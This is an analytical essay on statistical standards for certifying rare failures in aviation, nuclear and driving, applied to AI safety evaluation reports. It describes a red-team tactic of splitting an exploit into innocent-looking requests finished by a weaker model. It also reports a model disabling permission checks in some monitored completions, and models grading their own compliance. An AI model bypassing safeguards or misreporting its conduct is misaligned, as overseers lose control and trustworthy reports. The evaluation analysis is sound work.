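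### One catastrophe in a billion flight hours

Aviation has the most demanding target of these regimes. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) requires that any failure condition likely to kill several people have an average probability "on the order of" 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated one severe accident per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of these to aircraft systems, so they wanted at most one system-caused accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them.

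Manufacturers show compliance by combining component failure rates in a calculation, not by flying for billions of hours. For example, if a hidden fault is present with probability one in 1,000, and a second failure that turns it into a catastrophe occurs once in a million hours, the calculated rate of catastrophe is 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA attaches no confidence level to the result. It asks applicants to treat uncertain component data conservatively, and it accepts a result within a factor of three of the target as "on the order of" it. It also warns that the number alone is not enough. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability.

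Multiplying component rates works only if the failures are independent, and it works badly for software, which has no parts that wear out and whose design errors are present in every copy from the first flight. For complex systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible and relies on development assurance, a set of requirements for specifying, reviewing and verifying the design that become stricter as the possible consequences of failure become worse. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the statement in DO-178C, the industry's software standard, that methods for predicting reliability from development data did not provide "results in which confidence can be placed".

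In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so a single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and a failure-free test would have to run three times as long to give a 95% bound at that failure rate. For the FAA's somewhat easier target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the failure-free test would still take 34 years with 10,000 copies.

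They also examined two possible shortcuts. The first, reliability growth modeling, extrapolates from the errors that programmers have already found and fixed. In one program, the first six failure rates fell along a fairly straight line on a logarithmic scale. If that trend continued, programmers would have to fix 23 errors to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years. The second shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. This would achieve extreme reliability if the versions failed independently, but establishing independence would require observing how often they fail together, which experiments cannot do at such low failure rates.

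Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion in the same year. A simple Bayesian calculation illustrates their argument. If an assessor initially gives equal weight to all failure rates, then after t hours without a failure the probability of surviving another s hours is

t/(t + s).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without a failure. To put the risk of failure in the next hour at one in a billion, an assessor must already have seen about a billion hours without a failure. Only strong prior evidence can reduce the number of hours required.

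Defenders of the software standard have argued that it is right not to ask for a demonstration of 10⁻⁹, because nobody can provide one. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that regulators still need to know which development practices lead to fewer accidents, and that this is a question about probabilities. They complain that the industry has collected little evidence on it. For instance, nobody records how often a property that engineers have "proved" about a program turns out to be false.

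The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed under them, together with the fail-safe rules, have been acceptably safe in service. This record is good evidence for the regime as a whole, but it comes from software that engineers wrote to a specification, so it is a much weaker guide to a flight controller that learned its behaviour from data.

### Software that acts once a year

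Butler and Finelli found that testers can certify extreme reliability for one kind of system, the kind that rarely receives inputs. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. This doesn't help with a flight controller, which handles ten or more inputs a second, but it does help with an emergency reactor shutdown system, which may have to act only about once a year. If the shutdown system fails on at most one demand in 10,000, it fails dangerously at most about once in 10,000 years, or about 10⁻⁸ times per hour.

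In *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, tells its inspectors to expect evidence that bounds the probability of failure on demand with 95% to 99% confidence. Supporting a limit of one in 10,000 at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure, which is the number given by the exact binomial calculation. For the risk model of a whole plant, 50% confidence may be enough, which reduces the number to about 7,000. A system exactly at the limit has an even chance of passing this shorter test, so the test would be a poor basis for a certificate.

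ONR also requires testers to draw demands at random, in proportion to how often they would arise in operation, and to start each test with the system in the same state. If the system fails, its developers must correct the fault and test the new version. It is hard to know which demands will arise when emergencies are rare. In a study that the NRC describes, American and Korean laboratories took the demands from the accident sequences in the risk model of a test reactor. The main protection system at Sizewell B, a British power station, went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of one failure in 1,000. If the system passes them all, 5,000 tests give 99.3% confidence in that claim.

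ONR considers one in 10,000 the lowest failure probability that anyone can currently justify claiming for a single computer-based safety system. Running more tests does not justify a lower figure. Littlewood and Strigini point out that fast computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that judges the results is correct. If that program cannot recognise some kind of failure, 46 million tests will miss it just as 46,000 would.

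ONR expects the case for the software to rest primarily on two things other than the tests: a demonstration that its developers followed good practice throughout, and a thorough examination of the finished product by an independent team. For the most critical systems, that team must analyse the source code. In a common position published with other nuclear regulators, ONR also rejects any assessment limited to testing the end product. A research report for ONR found that high-risk industries outside nuclear power typically use methods no more advanced than these, and that only the space industry takes a comparably probabilistic approach to software.

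When a reactor needs more reliable protection than one system can provide, engineers add a second. Sizewell B needed protection that would fail on no more than one demand in ten million. Its designers claimed one failure in 1,000 demands for the computer-based system and one in 10,000 for a simple hardware system, and multiplied the two, which assumes that the systems fail independently. If the computer-based system also failed whenever the hardware system did, the pair would fail once in 10,000 demands, 1,000 times as often as the product implies. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) considers it an open question whether two complex computer systems can be independent enough to justify multiplying, so it normally expects the second system to be simple hardware.

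### Miles on the road

The best-known calculation for autonomous cars comes from researchers, not a regulator. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a classical test requires 275 million miles without a death. They also calculated how far cars would have to drive to estimate the death rate to within 20% of its true value with 95% confidence. By the normal approximation, this takes (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that means 8.8 billion miles, which would take 100 cars 400 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

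Observing the same 96 events takes only about 125 million miles if the researcher counts reported injuries, and about 51 million if she counts reported crashes. Operators therefore report mostly on the more common outcomes. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared 56.7 million miles of its driving with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. They reported 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a 95% interval from 87% to 99%. The reduction in crashes with a suspected serious injury was 85%, but the interval was wider, from 39% to 99%, because there were so few of these crashes.

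That mileage is too short to show whether the fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers. At the average American rate, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over the same distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have a 54% chance of causing none. The comparison also depends on an estimate of the human crash rate, which researchers have to correct because drivers leave many minor crashes unreported. An error in that correction does not shrink as the fleet drives further.

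### Where the pattern breaks

| Regime | Quantity bounded | Confidence (one-sided) | Method | If testing falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes drugs, 2008 rules | Ratio of heart-event rates, below 1.8 and then 1.3 | 97.5% | Approximate | Approval at 1.8, with a later trial |
| Reactor accident models | 95th percentile of, for example, temperature | 95% | Exact | Prescribed model features |
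| Aircraft metals | Strength that 99% or 90% of the material exceeds | 95% | Exact, or a fitted curve | Specification minimum from 30 tests |
| Audits | Overstated share of the accounts | Auditor's judgement | Stringer bound | Credit for the company's controls |
| UK reactor protection software | Failures per demand, down to 10⁻⁴ | 95% to 99% | Exact | Simple hardware as a second system |
| Aircraft systems | Catastrophic failures per flight hour, 10⁻⁹ | None stated | Calculation from component rates | Development assurance |

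Metals reverse the first half of the pattern, because a producer uses an approximation when data are scarce. The distribution-free bound needs the most data, 299 specimens, so a producer with only 100 has to make assumptions about the distribution and fit a curve. This is tolerable because there is long experience with how the strength of metals varies, and because the 1% limit is not far beyond the range of the data. A certifier who fitted a curve to the severity scores of a new kind of system would have neither advantage.

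Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wants evidence about design and process for any claim that nuclear software fails less often than about three times in ten demands, not only for claims that testing cannot support. Showing a failure rate below one in 100 with 99% confidence takes only 459 tests without a failure, but ONR does not accept those tests alone. Its reason is that software can contain faults that the chosen tests would not reveal, which is as true for a lenient limit as for a strict one.

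None of the regimes in the table uses a statistical test to support a failure limit stricter than one in 10,000. Where they need a stricter limit, they multiply less extreme probabilities. Reactor engineers combine a rare accident with a 5% chance of exceeding a limit, Sizewell B's designers combined two protection systems, and aircraft manufacturers combine a hidden fault with a second failure. A certifier of a learned system could do the same. If an independent safeguard caught all but one in 1,000 of the system's failures, 2,995 clean trials of the system would support a combined limit of one in a million, at 95% confidence if the safeguard's miss rate were known with certainty. The certifier would also need evidence that the safeguard catches the failures the system is most likely to produce, which trials of the system alone cannot provide.

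## Would today's AI evaluation reports meet those standards?

AI developers usually release a major model with a system card, a long report on the tests they ran beforehand. To judge one of its safety results by the standards of other industries, a reader needs seven facts: the number of failures, the number of independent trials, what counted as one trial, an upper bound on the failure rate and the method used to calculate it, how strongly the trials depend on one another, how the test conditions compare with actual use, and the failure-rate limit the developer set before testing. A reader who has the first three can calculate the Clopper–Pearson bound herself, but a reported failure rate of 0% alone could come from 50 trials or 50,000.

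Kaur proposes a longer template with 22 entries and argues that developers already have nearly all the information needed to complete it when they finish a test. If so, they could fill most of the gaps in published reports with little extra work.

### What the public benchmarks can support

The eight public test suites that Kaur examined measure different things. The largest is a 2,100-question multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, and XSTest uses 250 prompts to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. Kaur therefore uses only their sizes. The next table gives the chance that a model completes a test without a failure, assuming the prompts are independent.

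| Prompts | Model that fails 1 in 100 | Model that fails 1 in 1,000 | Model that fails 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (XSTest) | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| 520 (AdvBench) | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| 2,100 (largest suite) | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% |

Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to certify a failure rate of at most one in 100, but none is large enough to certify one in 1,000. AdvBench would have to be 576 times its size to certify one in 100,000.

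Kaur argues that such benchmarks have some value. Seeing no failures in 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if a model fails 0.5% of the time as if it fails 1% of the time, which is substantial evidence for the lower rate over the higher one. Comparing two tested models takes more data. If one fails 0.5% of the time and the other 1%, a test with 520 prompts each has only a 23% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,700 prompts per model.

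Kaur also shows how a developer could decide before testing how strong the evidence must be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, and that the developer initially considers the safe and unsafe failure rates equally likely. A test with no failures must then be at least 100 times as likely at the safe rate as at the unsafe rate. The test needs 915 prompts if the two rates are 0.5% and 1%, and 9,204 if they are 0.05% and 0.1%. These numbers depend on the assumed harms and starting odds, but a developer who publishes those assumptions before the test cannot adjust them to suit the result.

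### The one harm rate with both counts

Kaur found only one harm result with exact counts of both failures and trials in nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. That result, the 2023 figure for Claude 2, was four of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled for each. None of the nine documents reported how strongly the trials depended on one another.

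A reader can narrow down the missing count of harmful responses. According to the card, about half of the responses to one of the four prompts were harmful, which means two or three of five. Each of the other three prompts produced between one and five harmful responses. The total is therefore between 5 and 18 of 1,640, or 0.3% to 1.1% of responses. An auditor could treat each prompt's share of harmful responses as a taint and apply the Stringer bound. At 95% confidence, this gives an upper bound of about 1.4% if the total is 5 and 2.6% if it is 18.

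The rate per response is the right measure for ordinary users. But someone trying to misuse the model can ask five times, so the relevant figure for them is the 1.2% of prompts that produce harm at least once in five tries.

### Anthropic's cards from autumn 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes a test with no failures and the count needed to compute a bound. Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker that tried to get useful information from Fable 5.1 on 100 harmful queries and failed every time. The exact 95% upper bound on the attacker's success rate is 2.95%. On another 100 queries, about subjects with both harmful and legitimate uses, the attacker succeeded twice, which gives a bound of 6.2%. Gray Swan also tested 24 files with known security flaws and obtained no working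 exploit, but the bound is 11.7% because the sample was smaller.

Independent trials are harder to count when the testers are human. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1, sent over 6,500 requests and never got a complete working exploit from the model alone. A tester who adapts each request to the last answer is running one long trial. Kaur counts such a campaign as a single trial however many prompts it contains, and counts a second only if someone starts again with a different operator or random seed. If the 6,500 requests made up 20 independent campaigns, the bound would be 14%, whereas applying the rule of three to the individual requests would give 0.05%.

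The testers also had to decide what counted as a failure. In four sessions they obtained an exploit by splitting the job into innocent-looking requests and having a weaker model supply the missing steps. Anthropic points out that those steps were the critical ones and expects that such models could do as well unaided. That is a reasonable way to judge what Fable 5.1 adds. A certifier concerned with whether an attack succeeds would count the four sessions as failures, and she would have to set that rule before the test.

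Anthropic reports rates with margins of error for requests that clearly violate its usage policy. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% (± 0.73%) of these requests through the API with no system prompt, and to 99.53% (± 0.08%) on the consumer site claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. Harmful responses were about eleven times as common through the API. Reporting both rates is good practice because it shows how much the conditions of use matter.

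The margins are less informative than they look because Anthropic doesn't give the number of responses alongside them or state the type of interval. If they are ordinary 95% Wald margins for independent responses, they imply about 3,600 responses through the programming interface and 28,000 on claude.ai. The margin for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, in the same table would imply 53,000. Anthropic may have collected fewer responses from Fable 5.1 or calculated the margins differently, but a reader can't tell which.

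With 28,000 responses, the claude.ai figure would mean about 130 were harmful, enough for a normal approximation to work well. Dependence between responses is a bigger concern. The prompts come in seven languages. If they are translations of the same requests, and responses to the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 4 and the true margin of error is twice as wide as one calculated assuming independence.

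Fable 5.1 refused 0% of harmless requests through the API, the only rate in its table without a margin of error. Whatever the reason for the omission, a Wald margin would have been zero. The exact upper bound on the refusal rate would be 0.3% if the test used 1,000 independent prompts and 0.03% if it used 10,000.

Elsewhere Anthropic describes the structure of a test well enough for readers to calculate bounds themselves. A new test of influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. If a model behaved appropriately in all 160 conversations, the bound on its failure rate would be 1.9% if the conversations were independent, but 17% without any assumption about how conversations from the same scenario are related.

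The reports also give many counts for tests of dangerous ability. For example, Mythos 5.1 produced 245 full exploits in 250 trials against the Firefox browser. Anthropic could also report harmful responses as a count out of total trials without extra work.

However, a count is reliable only if the judge is. In ExploitGym, a test of 869 real software flaws, the model under evaluation judges whether its own exploit used the intended flaw. In their experiment on deception, Fogliato and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 rated 97% of its own conversations compliant, while GPT-5.5 rated only 64% of those same conversations compliant. They tested three models with three judges, and no ranking of the models held under every judge. They do name the type of interval they report, a 90% Wilson interval.

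### OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-priority instructions. OpenAI does not give the counts behind these percentages. The exact bound on the failure rate would be 0.047%, almost five times the observed rate, if the 99.99% came from one failure in 10,000 independent attempts, but 0.017% if it came from ten failures in 100,000.

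OpenAI averages the injection results per query to the model, but attackers can try again. At a failure rate of 0.21% per attempt, someone with 100 independent attempts would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI handles this better in its jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It plots those results against the number of attempts the attacker gets, and a model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

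OpenAI gives 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts but does not name the method. Half the prompts come from an attacking model that OpenAI kept out of training, which tests whether Astra is also robust to attacks it wasn't trained on. OpenAI warns that the comparison is biased against earlier models, because the attackers wrote the prompts to defeat them.

The largest sample in the card is a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because these tasks resemble real work, the result is more direct evidence about behaviour in use than results from attacks are. But the precision of the ratio depends on the number of flags, not the number of tasks. If Astra had 10 flags and Sol had 20, the approximate interval used in the diabetes trials would extend up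 to a ratio of 1.07, so Astra could be slightly worse. With 100 and 200 flags, the upper limit would be 0.64.

Both companies also use statistical tests to dismiss small declines. OpenAI writes that a drop in Astra's performance on hateful image requests "is not statistically significant". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes slightly lower scores on election integrity as within the margin of error. These statements may be correct, but almost any decline is statistically insignificant in a small test. Kaur calculates that two runs of a 400-prompt benchmark would miss a doubling of the failure rate from 0.5% to 1% about 81% of the time. The FDA's diabetes rules put the burden of proof on the drug's maker, so a trial that was too small counted against the drug.

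### Would any of the other regimes accept these results?

The table applies the seven questions to one result from each kind of test.

| | Fable 5.1: Gray Swan's harmful queries | Fable 5.1: harmful requests on claude.ai | GPT-6 Astra: prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 0 | 0.47%, no count | 0.21%, no count |
| Trials | 100 | Not given | Not given |
| Trial unit | One query, pursued by an automated attacker | One response | One query to the model under attack |
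| Upper bound | None quoted (exact: 2.95%) | ± 0.08%, type not given | None quoted |
| Dependence between trials | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Link to use | Queries chosen by the testers | Near-final system prompt, but no other production safeguards | Attacks by an automated attacker |
| Limit fixed beforehand | None stated | None stated | None stated |

Gray Swan's sample is large enough for the criterion reactor engineers use, which requires only 59 runs without a failure. However, the engineers would object that nobody drew the queries at random from a stated distribution. The sample is also far smaller than the 299 specimens required for the strictest distribution-free bound on aircraft metals.

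Drug regulators accept an approximate interval for results like the claude.ai one, provided that the result is based on a hundred or more harmful responses. They would also ask for the counts and a limit set in advance. The prompt-injection result has no counts, no preset limit and no bound, so no regime that relies on a statistical test could assess it. Britain's nuclear regulator would not accept any of the three results on its own, because it also wants evidence about how the developers built the system.

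A missing limit is harder to repair than a missing count, because nobody can credibly set a limit after seeing the result. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this complaint about the biology tests in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card for the successor model that Anthropic released in November. Anthropic reports somewhat higher scores than before and concludes that the model remains below its threshold for helping to develop novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion but asks what score would have reversed it.

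### What guidance asks for

Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) is the usual starting point for statistics in language-model evaluation. Miller recommends publishing a standard error with every score and, where questions come in groups, a clustered standard error, which allows for correlation within groups. When two models answer the same questions, he recommends analysing the differences question by question. These are good rules for comparing accuracies, but the resulting intervals are approximate. For pass/fail questions they are Wald intervals, which are useless when nothing fails because their width is then zero.

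Official guidance is mostly less demanding than those standards. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the American standards institute NIST, calls for measures of uncertainty alongside test results but doesn't prescribe a kind of interval. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models requires rigorous evaluation of systemic risks, but it lets developers express their risk estimates qualitatively and sets no confidence level. A company can therefore follow either document without publishing a guaranteed bound.

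Regulators of specific products go further. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks makers of AI-enabled medical devices for confidence intervals on their performance results, but does not require exact ones. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, comes closest to asking for a guarantee. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, it expects applicants to provide quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. These bounds usually hold at every sample size, but for large neural networks they are often too loose to be useful.

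Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, try instead to make existing results easier to interpret. They drew 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation, interviewed 12 practitioners and built a tool that collects about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. The tool flags missing test settings, incomplete documentation and differences between set-ups, and shows who reported each result. None of these four signals measures sampling error. The format also deliberately lets evaluators leave fields empty, and it does not require them to report an interval, guaranteed or otherwise.

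Reuel and colleagues' audit suggests that intervals are only part of the problem. They found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and that 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. For a model that scores 80% on 500 questions, sampling error gives a 95% margin of only 3.5 percentage points, so differences in set-up can exceed the error that an interval covers.

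The cards leave commitments made before a test, such as a pass limit or a fixed sample size, to separate preregistration systems. That makes the cards easier to adopt, because software can fill them in from published material, but a complete card would not show whether the developer chose the limit before or after seeing the data.

### Are these tests meant to certify anything?

Developers could fairly reply that most tests in a system card don't estimate how often a model fails in use, so they shouldn't be judged as certificates. A test of dangerous ability measures what a model can do at its best, and one verified exploit is enough to show that it can write one. OpenAI separates the two purposes in its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6. It runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which accounts for most use, and capability tests at the highest, to find an upper limit on what the model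 can do.

Other tests deliberately collect hard cases. OpenAI built one set from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and states that error rates on it do not represent average traffic. If a regulator imposed a failure limit on that set, meeting it would not establish a failure rate anywhere else, and the limit would give developers a reason to write easier tests. Hard prompts are more useful than random ones for tracking progress between models, and an approximate interval for the difference in their error rates is usually good enough.

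Red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, can also provide strong evidence without being a random sample. Kaur compares how likely an attack is to succeed against an unsafe model and against a safe one. If a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against safe ones, a single failed campaign is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence, if the unsafe model failed on one prompt in 1,000 and the safe model on one in 2,000. But if the campaign succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failed campaign is only 1.5 times as likely with a safe model.

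These rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. To measure them, a developer would run the same attack on a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that developers often build such models but almost never report how often the attack succeeds on them. Until they do, an attack may have failed because the model is safe or because the attacker was weak.

The defence no longer applies when a developer goes from reporting that it looked and found nothing to claiming that something is absent or rare. Anthropic reports only what it found when it writes that it has not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and it adds that it does not expect its safeguards to be perfectly robust. But it makes a claim about frequency when it reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety restrictions or disabled permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of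 monitored completions during internal use. This figure comes from real conditions of use, which most tests lack, but it covers only what the monitors caught. A bound on the true rate would also require the number of completions and the share of incidents that the monitors miss.

A conclusion that a model falls short of a dangerous threshold is also a claim of absence. One success can prove that a model has an ability, but any number of failures may reflect poor testing. Test results therefore need no error bars when they show a danger, but they need a positive control, and preferably a confidence bound, when a developer uses them to justify release.

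No test of practical size will be enough for the worst outcomes. If the largest feasible benchmark has 100,000 prompts, Kaur calculates that passing every prompt would only about double the odds that a model fails once in 144,000 prompts rather than once in 72,000. If both rates were lower, with one still half the other, the odds would shift less. Kaur advises developers to acknowledge this limit and name the other evidence they rely on, instead of building ever larger benchmarks. Much of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) follows this approach. It uses experience with earlier models, the training process and safeguards such as monitoring to argue that unknown, severe misalignment is "very unlikely" and that expected harm from known misalignment is "low".

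This resembles aviation's reliance on development assurance, but two differences weaken the comparison. First, the FAA's target is a number, which a company cannot redefine after poor results. When Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, readers could see the direction of the change but not its size. Second, aircraft manufacturers must satisfy an outside authority, whereas Anthropic wrote the policy and makes the final judgement, though it draws on evidence from outside testers.
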